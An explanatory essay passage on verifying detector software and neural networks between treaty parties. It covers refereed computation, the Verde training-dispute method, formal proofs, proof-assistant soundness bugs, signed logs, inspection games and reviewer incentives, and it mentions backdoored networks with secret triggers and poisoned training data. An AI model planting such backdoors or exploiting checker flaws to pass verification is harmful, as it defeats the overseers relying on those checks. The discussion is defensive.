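Even a correctly run test may not be the right one. If the network rejects all 1,000 of Alice's fakes, she can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 0.3% of similar fakes. But she learns nothing about kinds of fakes she hasn't thought of, or about the software around the network. The test should therefore cover the whole program, from the sensor reading to the lamp, though it would still almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

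Bob has reason to worry about the tests too, because he isn't allowed to see them. Alice could include spectra of real warheads, label them as fakes and then announce that his network had failed. The countries can guard against this with cut-and-choose. Alice commits to 2,000 tests, and Bob picks 1,000 for her to reveal. If those are fair, the countries use the other 1,000 in secret. If she has mislabelled ten, the chance that he picks none of them is slightly less than 1 in 1,024. Alice has to reveal half of her secret tests each time, and the method works only if Bob can recognise an unfair test.

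## Turning a dispute into a check anyone can repeat

A reviewer's objection can stop the detector's release only if the other reviewers can test it. That is easy when the evidence is an input to match(), which everyone can run in an instant. It is much harder if Bob says he spent a month training his neural network on the agreed data, and Alice's engineers repeat the training and get different weights. At least one country has made a mistake or lied, but a neutral state with one ordinary computer can't repeat a month of training to find out which.

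The parties can often reduce such a dispute to a question that a weak computer, or a person working by hand, can settle. If they disagree about the result of a calculation, they can look for the first step where their results differ. If they disagree about whether a program can ever misbehave, its author can supply a proof for everyone to check. If they disagree about who sent what, they can consult signed records.

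### Finding the first wrong step

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered someone with a weak computer who gives the same calculation to several powerful ones. Their method, refereed computation, finds the correct answer as long as at least one of the powerful ones is honest.

Suppose Alice and Bob run match() on a published test spectrum of eight numbers. At each step the program adds one squared difference to a running total. The threshold is again 100. Alice gets 129 and says the detector must reject the object, while Bob gets 66 and says it must accept it.

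| Step | Difference | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 39 | 39 |
| 5 | 2 | 43 | 43 |
| 6 | 9 | 124 | 61 |
| 7 | 1 | 125 | 62 |
| 8 | 2 | 129 | 66 |

Both commit to all their totals, and the referee searches by halves:

1. The referee asks for the totals after step 4. Both are 39, so the disagreement starts later.
2. The totals after step 6 are 124 and 61, so it starts at step 5 or 6.
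3. The totals after step 5 are both 43, so it starts at step 6.

The referee now does step 6 alone. Since 43 + 9² = 124, Alice is right. Bob doubled the 9 instead of squaring it.

Each question halves the number of steps in doubt, so eight steps take three questions. A calculation of a billion steps takes 30 questions, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

Bob can't avoid being caught by lying about other steps. If he had claimed a total of 50 after step 4, the referee would have searched the first four steps instead. The search always ends at a single step where Bob and Alice agree on the total before it but not the total after it. If Alice is honest, both her totals are correct, so Bob's total after that step must be wrong.

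In a real program, each step can depend on anything in memory, so the parties exchange hashes of the whole memory instead of totals. A hash tree lets them show the referee only the few numbers that the disputed step uses and prove that these belong to the memory they committed to. The same three researchers built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, tried it on cloud servers, and concluded in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that the method was practical. Their method doesn't suit the spectrum of a real warhead, because Alice would need all the data to run the calculation herself.

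If both parties are dishonest, they can agree on the same wrong answer, and there will be no dispute to referee. If they give different wrong answers, the referee may reject one and accept the other.

The honest party must also answer in time. Without a deadline, Bob could avoid losing by not answering. But if anyone who misses a deadline loses, he could win by cutting off Alice's communications, so the deadlines should be long and she should have several ways to reach the referee. At one question a day, a dispute over a billion steps would take a month. The referee can speed this up by asking for more hashes at a time. If each round divides the disputed stretch into 100 parts, five rounds are enough.

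### Refereeing the training of a model

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to machine learning. Suppose Alice and Bob each train the network from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. At each training step, the computer runs the network on a few examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. If the final weights differ, the referee first looks for the training step where the difference began.

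Hashing all the weights after every step would take too long, so each side saves only, say, 20 checkpoints during training. The referee compares their hashes and finds the first stretch where the two sides end with different results. Alice and Bob rerun that stretch, saving 20 more checkpoints within it. They repeat this until one training step is left. The rerunning adds less than 6% to the original work. For a model with 8 billion weights, the 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

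A single training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee. Alice and Bob therefore list every operation in the step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which their lists differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed design. If they disagree about the inputs, the honest party can prove its version from the earlier hashes. The referee runs the operation only if they agree on everything except the result. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

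Two honest parties can also get different weights, because processors round numbers and may add them in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Even the smallest difference in the weights changes the hash, so the referee would declare an honest party wrong for using a different kind of chip.

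To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operations that makes different GPUs do order-sensitive arithmetic in the same order. This slows the GPUs down, because they normally save time by doing many additions at once.

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
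| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126%, for fine-tuning only |

At least two parties must also do the same work, so fine-tuning the largest model would take about 4.5 times as much computing as one ordinary run. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof of the same calculation would need, which Arun and colleagues put at no less than 10,000 times the computing of the calculation itself.

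An earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh has each party calculate with extra digits and record how it rounded the results. Arun and colleagues report that it adds only 20% to 40% overhead to training. But it produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and it fails if any error is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

Verde isn't ready for the largest AI models. RepOps gives matching results only when each party uses a single GPU, and it supports only 32-bit numbers. Companies train large models on many GPUs and often use shorter numbers to save time and memory. Verde also only shows whether somebody followed the agreed training procedure. If the agreed data includes examples Bob slipped in to teach the network a backdoor, Alice will get the same rigged network as he does, so they will have nothing to dispute.

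### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

A referee can establish what match() does with one spectrum. But Alice may want to know that it never returns yes when a spectrum's distance exceeds the threshold, and there are far too many spectra to try. She can ask Bob for a *formal proof*, a chain of small steps that each follow a fixed rule, so a simple program can check them.

The claim that the running total in match() never falls below zero has a short proof. The total starts at zero, and each step adds a square, which is never negative. So if the total isn't negative before a step, it isn't negative afterwards either. A checker has to confirm only these few facts to establish the claim for every possible spectrum.

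George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. For Alice and Bob, it would go like this:

1. Alice publishes the rules that the program must obey, for example that it never writes outside its own part of the memory.
2. Bob sends her the compiled program with a proof that it obeys them.
3. Alice's computer works out from the program itself what has to be true for it to obey the rules.
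4. Her checker tests whether Bob's proof establishes exactly that.

Finding a proof can take months, but checking it is usually quick, so Bob does nearly all the work. Alice needs to trust only her own checker and the tool that works out what Bob has to prove, not Bob, his compiler or any AI system that helped him write the proof. Because the proof is about the compiled program, even a compiler like Thompson's can't insert anything that breaks the rules. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, a formal proof doesn't keep the program secret.

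Engineers have already proved important properties of some of the software that a detector needs. That software includes seL4, the core of an operating system used in unmanned military helicopters, and CompCert, a compiler for C. Alice and Bob could build the detector with both and have their reviewers concentrate on the rest.

### Errors in the checkers

People write formal proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq. Only a small part of a proof assistant, its kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. If the kernel has a *soundness error*, it can accept a proof of a false statement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Bob could use such an error to "prove" that a rigged detector is safe.

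In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for bugs. He found seven soundness errors in Rocq, which its developers then fixed. The errors were in Rocq's code and not in the logic behind it, so a separately written checker might not have had them.

Lean's users can choose from many such checkers. Lean (2026) lists several written in different programming languages and notes that disagreements between them reveal bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, lists 36 entries, some of them variants of the same checker. It tests each on valid and invalid proofs that anyone can download. Fifteen entries rejected all 97 invalid proofs.

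An attacker can still write one proof that exploits bugs in two checkers at once. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. An AI system had helped him produce it. Both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains the flaw in Lean. The kernel replaced part of a definition with a simplified version and checked only that version. One piece of the original was missing from it, so the kernel never checked that piece, which could contain a false proof. Lean's release notes say that nanoda didn't have this flaw, but that Kumar had combined the Lean flaw with an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug, according to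 the official account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Arena has since turned the bug into a test for every checker.

In August, Lean's developers fixed several more soundness problems, including one that let the same false proof through both Lean's kernel and nanoda. They believe that another checker, lean4lean, would have rejected that proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find a different error, and nanoda caught the false proofs that exploited it. So an extra checker helps, but checkers can share mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

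Faults in the software around the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a fault in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel. For proofs whose authors may be dishonest, Lean recommends a tool called Comparator, which runs the author's files in isolation. Lean's instructions also explain how to add nanoda as a second checker. Lean reports that a kernel bug Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol did not affect Comparator's users, but Kumar's bug, six days later, did.

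AI models now find these errors quickly, which helps the developers but would also help Bob. Alice can make things harder for him by writing her own checker and keeping it secret until he has committed to his proof, as she might with a compiler in Wheeler's test. If her checker rejects a proof that his accepts, they can look for the first step where the checkers' results differ, and mathematicians can examine that step by hand. The countries should also keep every proof and check it again whenever someone fixes a bug. They might then discover that they had approved a rigged detector, though perhaps only after it had accepted a fake.

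### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a program meets its *specification*, the exact statement of what the program should do. Suppose Bob proposes this one:

*Whenever the distance is below the threshold, match() returns yes.*

He then submits a one-line program, "return yes". The program meets the specification, the proof is trivial, and every honest checker accepts it. But the detector will accept a block of wood, because the specification doesn't define a result for distances above the threshold.

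Alice can fix this by changing "whenever" to "if, and only if". Bob still has other options. For instance, the specification doesn't forbid the program from storing the spectrum or revealing a secret through the timing of its answer.

The numbers in the proof may also behave differently from those in the machine. Suppose the distance in the proof is an ordinary whole number, but the program stores it in 16 bits, so totals above 65,535 start again from zero. Bob builds a fake whose spectrum differs from the reference by 256 in one place and by 2 in another. The true distance is 256² + 2² = 65,540, but the program stores it as 4, and the detector accepts the fake. The proof is correct for the mathematical description of match() but doesn't hold for the program in the detector.

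Proof-carrying code reduces this risk because the proof is about the compiled program. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests writing the software in Lean, so that only Lean's compiler could introduce a difference between the program the proof covers and the one that runs. The countries could check that compiler separately.

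Alice also needs to make sure Bob's proof is about the specification she agreed to. According to an older description of Comparator on Ecosyste.ms, whoever checks a proof must control the file that contains the statement, and should not compile the untrusted proof beforehand, because that could alter the statement without the checker noticing.

No proof can show that a specification includes everything Alice and Bob care about, but they can test it by asking reviewers to write the worst program that still meets it. If a program that always returns "yes" meets the specification, the specification needs more work. Reviewing the specification this way is easier than reviewing the detector, because a good specification can be much shorter than the program.

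### Records that identify who was at fault

Some disputes are about what people did. Suppose Alice's inspectors find a backdoor in a correction from Bob's laboratory. The laboratory insists that it sent a clean file and that the inspectors added the backdoor.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system of signed records for such cases. Each party keeps a log of every message it sends or receives. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

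h_k = H(h_{k−1}, s_k, t_k, H(c_k))

Here H is the hash function, s_k is the entry's number, t_k is its type, and c_k is its content. Changing an old entry would therefore change every later hash.

When Bob's laboratory sends the correction, it records the message in its log and attaches a signature that covers the new entry. Alice's inspectors check the signature, record the message in their own log and send back a signed receipt. If the inspectors later accuse the laboratory of sending a backdoor, they have to produce a file that matches the laboratory's signature. If they deny receiving anything, the laboratory can show their receipt.

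Bob could try to show Alice one log and a neutral reviewer another, which is called a split view. To catch this, everyone forwards the signatures they receive to a group of witnesses. If Bob has signed two different versions of entry 12, the two signatures together prove that he cheated.

Unlike the witnesses of a transparency log, these witnesses also check how Bob's software behaved. They run a reference copy of the software on the inputs from his log and compare the outputs with the ones he recorded. This *replay* works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. If an output differs, anyone can repeat the replay and see that Bob's system didn't do what it should have.

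Silence is harder to judge, because a lost message looks the same as a refusal to answer. PeerReview therefore distinguishes between a party that is *exposed*, which requires proof, and one that is *suspected*. If Alice complains that Bob has ignored a request, the witnesses forward the request to him, and he stays under suspicion until he answers. An honest party can always answer once its messages get through, so a false accusation can't keep it under suspicion indefinitely.

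Haeberlen and colleagues tried PeerReview on an email service spread over many computers. Three computers falsely reported that a stored item didn't exist, and the witnesses exposed them after the first such reply. But with five witnesses for each computer, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. In another test, file servers with two witnesses each could handle only about a third as many requests, because every server also had to check two others. Alice and Bob exchange so few messages that the overhead would hardly matter.

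Every dishonest party must have at least one honest witness. Even then, the witnesses learn only about actions that affect messages to honest parties. If Bob's laboratory sends a secret trigger to a corrupt reviewer and neither tells anyone, the other parties' records will not show it. A signed record can also be false. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Bob could likewise sign and log a false radiation reading, and a replay would reproduce the same result.

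### Disagreements that remain

None of these methods can settle whether a design is prudent. Suppose Alice wants a threshold of 60 and Bob wants 100. They run 1,000 simulated fakes and 1,000 simulated real warheads through the detector:

| Threshold | Fakes accepted | Real warheads rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |

If Alice and Bob disagree about these numbers, a referee can work out who is right. But which threshold is better also depends on how much worse it is to miss a hidden warhead than to accuse an honest country of cheating, and they may reasonably differ about that. They may also disagree about whether the simulated fakes resemble the ones a real cheat would build.

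Intent is just as hard to establish. A reviewer can prove that a missing "&" disables a warning, as in Michael Dunphy's contest entry, but not that a programmer left it out of real code on purpose. The countries can avoid many of these arguments by rejecting the program for the flaw itself, whatever the programmer intended.

A party may also obey the rules while defeating their purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a storage network whose members choose how much space to contribute. Someone who offers none but uses everyone else's space hasn't broken any rule, so PeerReview can't expose him unless the network requires a minimum contribution. Similarly, if Bob answers every request on the last permitted day, Alice can't prove that he is obstructing her unless the treaty also limits the total delay.

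The countries need to agree in advance on who will decide any remaining questions, perhaps a panel of neutral states, and on which detector they will use in the meantime. They should also list the questions that a check will settle. Otherwise, if a check goes against Bob, he can claim that the question was always a matter of judgement.

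## Making honest review worthwhile

A dispute about the detector can begin only if someone has inspected it closely enough to object. Inspection takes time and money, and usually reveals no problem. Alice and Bob therefore have to decide how often to inspect each other, and how to pay reviewers so that they actually read what they approve.

### How often Alice has to inspect

Game theorists call the first problem an *inspection game*. Every month Bob either complies with the treaty or cheats, and Alice either inspects or doesn't, and neither knows in advance what the other will do. Suppose Bob gains 10 if he cheats and gets away with it, but loses 90 if she catches him. An inspection costs Alice 1 and finds cheating half the time. Cheating that she doesn't catch costs her 100. On average, they can expect:

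| | Alice inspects | Alice doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Bob complies | Bob 0, Alice −1 | Bob 0, Alice 0 |
| Bob cheats | Bob −40, Alice −51 | Bob 10, Alice −100 |

The −40 is halfway between a gain of 10 and a loss of 90. If Alice inspects a fraction q of the time, she catches a cheat with probability q/2, so cheating earns Bob

10 × (1 − q/2) − 90 × q/2 = 10 − 50q

This is zero when q is 20%, and above that rate he does better by complying. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the general formula

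q = l / [λ(l + f)]

where l is the gain from cheating, f is the penalty and λ is the chance that an inspection finds the cheating. If Alice's inspections always found it, she would need to inspect only 10% of the time.

### Why some cheating remains

If Alice decides each month whether to inspect, she has no reason to spend money inspecting a country she expects to comply. But if she stops inspecting, Bob will cheat. The only stable outcome, or *equilibrium*, is for both to act at random. Alice inspects 20% of the time, and Bob cheats just often enough that an inspection saves Alice as much as it costs. If he cheats with probability p, an inspection saves her 0.5 × 100 × p on average and costs 1, so p is 2%.

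A harsher penalty doesn't reduce this 2%, because Bob's rate of cheating depends on Alice's costs, not his own. If the penalty rose from 90 to 190, Alice would inspect half as often and Bob would cheat as much as before. Kolokoltsov and colleagues mention that Tsebelis reached a similar conclusion about crime. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* also finds that no equilibrium guarantees compliance when both sides choose at the same time.

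In the equilibrium, Alice loses 2 a month on average, but she can do much better by committing to an inspection rate. If Bob knows that she will inspect 25% of the time whatever happens, he would lose 2.5 on average by cheating, so he complies, and her average loss falls to 0.25 a month. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits this idea to Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966. The inspector commits to choosing when to inspect with something like a roulette wheel, whose odds the other side can verify.

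The two countries can reuse the draw that chose one of the four detectors labelled 0 to 3. They hold it every month, and Alice inspects if the result is 0. She reveals her secret numbers only at the end of the year, so Bob can't tell in advance whether an inspection is coming. He then checks that she inspected exactly when the draw required. The treaty should include a penalty for skipping a required inspection.

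A fixed number of inspections is harder to use well. Suppose Alice may inspect only once over two months, and an inspection always finds cheating. If she inspects in the first month, Bob can cheat safely in the second. By von Stengel's formula, she should inspect in the first month only 1 time in 11 and otherwise wait until the second. Bob will then comply as long as she has an inspection left, and cheat once she has none. Deciding whether to inspect by a separate random draw each month avoids this problem, because there is never a last inspection.

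### How many items to check

Once Alice's inspectors arrive, they may have hundreds of detectors to check and time for only a few. Suppose a fraction p of the detectors are rigged, and the inspectors pick k at random and always recognise a rigged one. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − p, so all k are clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one rigged detector is therefore

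1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of the detectors are rigged, 20 checks have a 64% chance of catching at least one, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. If only 1% are rigged, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance. The formula slightly underestimates the chance of catching one in a small stock, because inspectors don't check the same detector twice.

Alice can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose she has checked n detectors and all were clean. If p were large, such a run would be very unlikely. It has a 5% chance when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for small p this gives

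p ≈ 3/n

So after 300 clean checks, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the detectors are rigged. The same rule gave the 0.3% limit for a neural network that had rejected all 1,000 of her fakes. If each check recognises only half of the rigged detectors, the limit doubles to about 2%.

Random checks are good at exposing widespread cheating but not at finding a single rigged detector. If Bob needs to rig only one detector among 1,000, inspectors who check 300 will miss it 70% of the time. They would have to check 950 for a 95% chance of finding it. Alice should therefore check every detector at any site where a single rigged one would do serious harm, and sample the detectors at other sites.

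### Approving without looking

The inspection game treats Alice as one person, but she has to pay reviewers who have interests of their own. Suppose reading one part of the detector's code carefully costs a reviewer 1,000 in time. He earns 20,000 if he finds a flaw, and he finds half of the flaws that are there. If only one part in 1,000 has a flaw, careful reading earns him an average of

0.001 × 0.5 × 20,000 = 10

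A reviewer saves 990 by approving the part unread, and his report looks the same as an honest reviewer's who found nothing. This is the *verifier's dilemma*. The more honest programmers are, the less a reviewer gains by checking their work.

The name comes from research on blockchains, shared records that many computers maintain together. Each computer is supposed to check new entries but earns nothing for doing so. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) blames this dilemma for temporarily disrupting the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

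Two obvious ways of paying reviewers don't ensure honest review. If Alice pays a fee for each review, the reviewer collects it whether or not he reads anything, and a higher fee doesn't change that. If she pays only for flaws, he won't look unless he expects to find some.

Adding reviewers can make fraud more common. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) studies *optimistic rollups*, systems that process payments outside the main blockchain and accept the results unless someone proves them wrong within a set period. One attentive reviewer is enough to stop a fraud. In the paper's example, a lone reviewer checks 99.9% of the time, but each of twelve reviewers checks only 44% of the time because the others might do the work. The chance that at least one checks is still 99.9%. But the reviewers must share the reward for exposing a fraud, so fraud has to be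 more common before checking pays. In equilibrium, false claims become almost four times as frequent.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, raising the reward for catching a cheat leads checkers to check less often. The reward comes out of the cheat's deposit, so a bigger reward discourages cheating and leaves less for checkers to find. The model assumes that everyone cares only about money, and Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer because some people are public-spirited or value their reputation.

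So far there is little evidence from working systems. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) argued that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because rollups at the time still relied on central operators.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Teutsch and Reitwießner's own remedy is to plant errors for reviewers to find. Their system, TrueBit, pays people to do large calculations and sometimes orders one of them to submit a wrong answer. Anyone who spots it wins a large prize.

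For Alice's reviewer, careful reading pays if the average prize at least covers the cost. If she plants an error in a fraction e of the jobs,

e × 0.5 × 20,000 ≥ 1,000

so e must be at least 10%. She could plant fewer errors and offer a bigger prize, but with one error in 1,000 jobs the prize would have to be 2 million. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these prizes the "Achilles' heel" of TrueBit. Whoever submits the wrong answer knows that it is wrong and can tip off a friend, who collects the prize without checking anything.

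Alice and Bob should therefore have a neutral party choose the jobs at random and plant the errors. This party commits to a list of the planted errors before the review starts, so that Bob cannot claim a real backdoor was a test. The countries must also build the detector from the original source, not the copy with the planted errors.

Reviewers mustn't be able to tell planted errors from real ones. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to ensure this for checks on compiled programs. The system turns each check into a logical puzzle that has a solution only if the program has a bug. A reviewer gets a bundle of puzzles, some of them fabricated so that the system already has a solution. He receives a basic payment only if he solves all the fabricated ones. Solving them all is some evidence that he also worked on the puzzles for which he reported no solution. The number of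 fabricated puzzles varies, because otherwise he could stop once he had solved that many.

Chen and colleagues hadn't yet built the part of the system that makes and disguises the puzzles. Disguising them would be even harder in source code, because a planted error has to look like something Bob's engineers might have written.

When the work has an exact answer, a system can test checkers without planting errors. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) contrasts TrueBit with Arbitrum, a rollup that instead introduced "attention challenges", which penalise anyone who isn't checking. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) works out the details of such a test. At random moments, the system picks a checker, who must supply the two hashes that combine to make the root of the latest hash tree. In the toy tree with four entries, anyone could see the root, 99, but a checker would need the entries to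 work out the 65 and 72 beneath it.

A checker who doesn't answer in time pays a fine. Lee, of the blockchain company Tokamak Network, calculated that fines under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds could keep every checker attentive. Alice could test the people who recompile the detector in the same way, by asking for the hash of a file that the compiler produces halfway through. But reading source code produces no such intermediate file, so she still needs planted errors to test the people who read it.

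### Copied reports, deposits and bribes

A lazy reviewer may copy someone else's work. Sealed reports stop him from copying a stranger, but not from sharing answers with a friend before either submits a report. Chen and colleagues' system gives each person a different but equivalent version of the same puzzle, so one person's answer doesn't work for another. The countries can similarly plant different errors in each reviewer's copy. If two reviewers submit the same report, at least one of them will have missed errors in his own copy.

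Money can also deter carelessness if reviewers put down a deposit. An honest reviewer in this example misses half the errors, so taking his deposit after a single miss would be unfair. But he would miss ten in a row only 1 time in 1,024, whereas someone who reads nothing would miss them all. The parties can therefore keep the deposit of anyone who misses ten in a row and rarely punish an honest reviewer.

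Bob should put down a deposit too, and lose it if a reviewer proves that his code contains a backdoor. The reviewer shouldn't receive all of it. Otherwise, Bob could get his money back by having an accomplice report the backdoor just before an honest reviewer does. Mamageishvili and Felten note that rollups avoid this by paying the finder only part of the deposit and destroying the rest.

Bribery is harder to prevent because Bob may have far more at stake than any reviewer. Suppose a backdoor is worth 10 million to him, and any of five reviewers could find it and earn 20,000. A reviewer who knows the others have been bribed also knows that he could collect the whole reward by reporting the backdoor. Bob therefore has to offer each of them more than 20,000, or a little over 100,000 in total. The bribes would cost more than the backdoor is worth only if the reward exceeded 2 million. The reward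 for planted errors can stay at 20,000, provided the reviewers don't know whether an error was planted until they report it.

Letting reviewers report flaws anonymously would help, because Bob couldn't tell which reviewer had taken his money and reported him anyway. But no reward will protect a reviewer whose government threatens him, which is another reason to choose reviewers from several countries.

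Bob may also bribe the people who pass the reports on. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* warns that an attacker could pay the people who run a blockchain's computers to leave out a proof of fraud. Chen and colleagues worried that the operator of their system might suppress bug reports, so they let anyone run another copy of the program that receives the reports and publicly announce any suppression. Alice's reviewers should likewise be able to send their evidence directly to every party.

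### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on reviewers' incentives comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, heavily polluting factories there had to submit an audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, and some had evidently not taken them.

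Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit and randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
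- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

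Under the old rules, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of this kind by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors. In response, the factories cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

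Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. For example, without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher pay and still accept a bribe. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

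Alice and Bob can copy most of this. They can both pay into one fund, choose reviewers by lot, and set fees that don't depend on whether a reviewer approves the detector. The repeat readings are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and get a comparable number, but if a second reviewer finds no flaw, that doesn't prove the first one read the code. To check that, Alice and Bob have to plant errors in the code and see whether the reviewer finds them.

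### When each side inspects the other

No court can make a state pay a fine of 90. If Alice catches Bob cheating, the worst she can usually do is end the treaty and stop complying herself. Bob then loses whatever the treaty was worth to him. If it was worth 3 a month and would have lasted another 30 months, he loses 90. Alice faces the same threat, because Bob inspects her detectors too. Fear of retaliation can keep both countries honest without anyone to enforce the rules.

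The threat weakens as the treaty nears its end. With ten months left, Bob has only 30 to lose, and Alice has to inspect 50% of the time to deter him. With three months left, he has 9 to lose, and even an inspection every month wouldn't be enough. The countries should therefore renew the treaty long before it expires, or leave out the end date.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose 5% of inspections wrongly report cheating, each country inspects the other in a quarter of the months, and either will quit at the first alarm. Even if both are honest, the treaty has only a 47% chance of lasting 30 months. Bob can now expect an average of about 21 more months of the treaty instead of 30, so he would lose about 63 if caught. Alice's 25% inspection rate is no longer enough to deter him, and she would have to inspect at least 27% of the time.

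If both countries respond by inspecting more, they cause more false alarms, and the treaty becomes worth even less. In this example, the inspection rate levels off when each inspects a little under 30% of the time. But if one inspection in five raised a false alarm, no rate of inspection would be high enough, and two honest countries would lose the treaty because neither could trust the other to keep it.

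Alice and Bob could agree to quit only if a second, independent inspection confirms the first. This cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, and an honest treaty then has a 96% chance of lasting 30 months. But both inspections detect real cheating only 25% of the time, so Alice has to start an inspection in at least 40% of months. Checkable evidence, such as an input that makes match() accept a fake, avoids this trade-off. The countries can save their harshest response for such evidence and respond to suspicion alone with another inspection.

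They should also announce in advance how they will respond. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) studied inspections that can raise false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies if the inspector announces the procedure beforehand. However, only one side inspects in their model.

### Programs that read each other

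Retaliation works only if the countries will meet again. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program equilibrium* (2004) how two parties could cooperate in a single encounter if each acted through a computer program that could read the other program's code.

Suppose Alice and Bob must each decide, once, whether to hand over honest records or false ones.

| | Bob is honest | Bob cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 3, Bob 3 | Alice 0, Bob 5 |
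| Alice cheats | Alice 5, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

In this *prisoner's dilemma*, Alice gets more by cheating whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If they choose for themselves, both cheat and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Now each submits a program, which receives the text of the other's program before it acts. Alice submits this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hand over honest records. Otherwise, hand over false ones.*

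If Bob submits the same program, both hand over honest records and get 3 each. If he submits anything else, Alice's program hands over false records, and he gets at most 1. So neither of them can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

Comparing texts is fragile. If Bob's engineers add a blank line, the two programs still behave identically but no longer match, and both countries end up with 1. The programs could instead look for a proof that the other will be honest, but finding one may be difficult or impossible. The simplest solution is for Alice and Bob to agree on the exact text beforehand.

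All this depends on Bob running the code he shows. If he can show Alice's program the agreed source code and run something else, he collects 5 and she gets nothing. To prevent this, Alice must be able to check that the compiled program matches its source and that Bob's machine has loaded it. She must also make sure that the program controls what Bob hands over. Otherwise, it can run as agreed while one of his officials replaces the records before they reach her.

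## Auditing AI models with several reviewers

Alice's program can decide whether to trust Bob's by reading it, but reading won't help much if Bob replaces match() with a neural network. Alice can hash the network's weights, copy them to every reviewer and have a referee check that Bob trained them as he claims, but she still won't know what the network will do.

The countries can't divide the work by lot either. Unlike a program, whose parts have separate jobs, a network usually spreads each behaviour over many weights that also serve other behaviours. Ten reviewers who each took a tenth of the weights would learn almost nothing, so each has to examine the whole model. They can still settle disputes as before, because anyone who finds an input that makes the network accept a fake can publish it, but such an input is hard to find.

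### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

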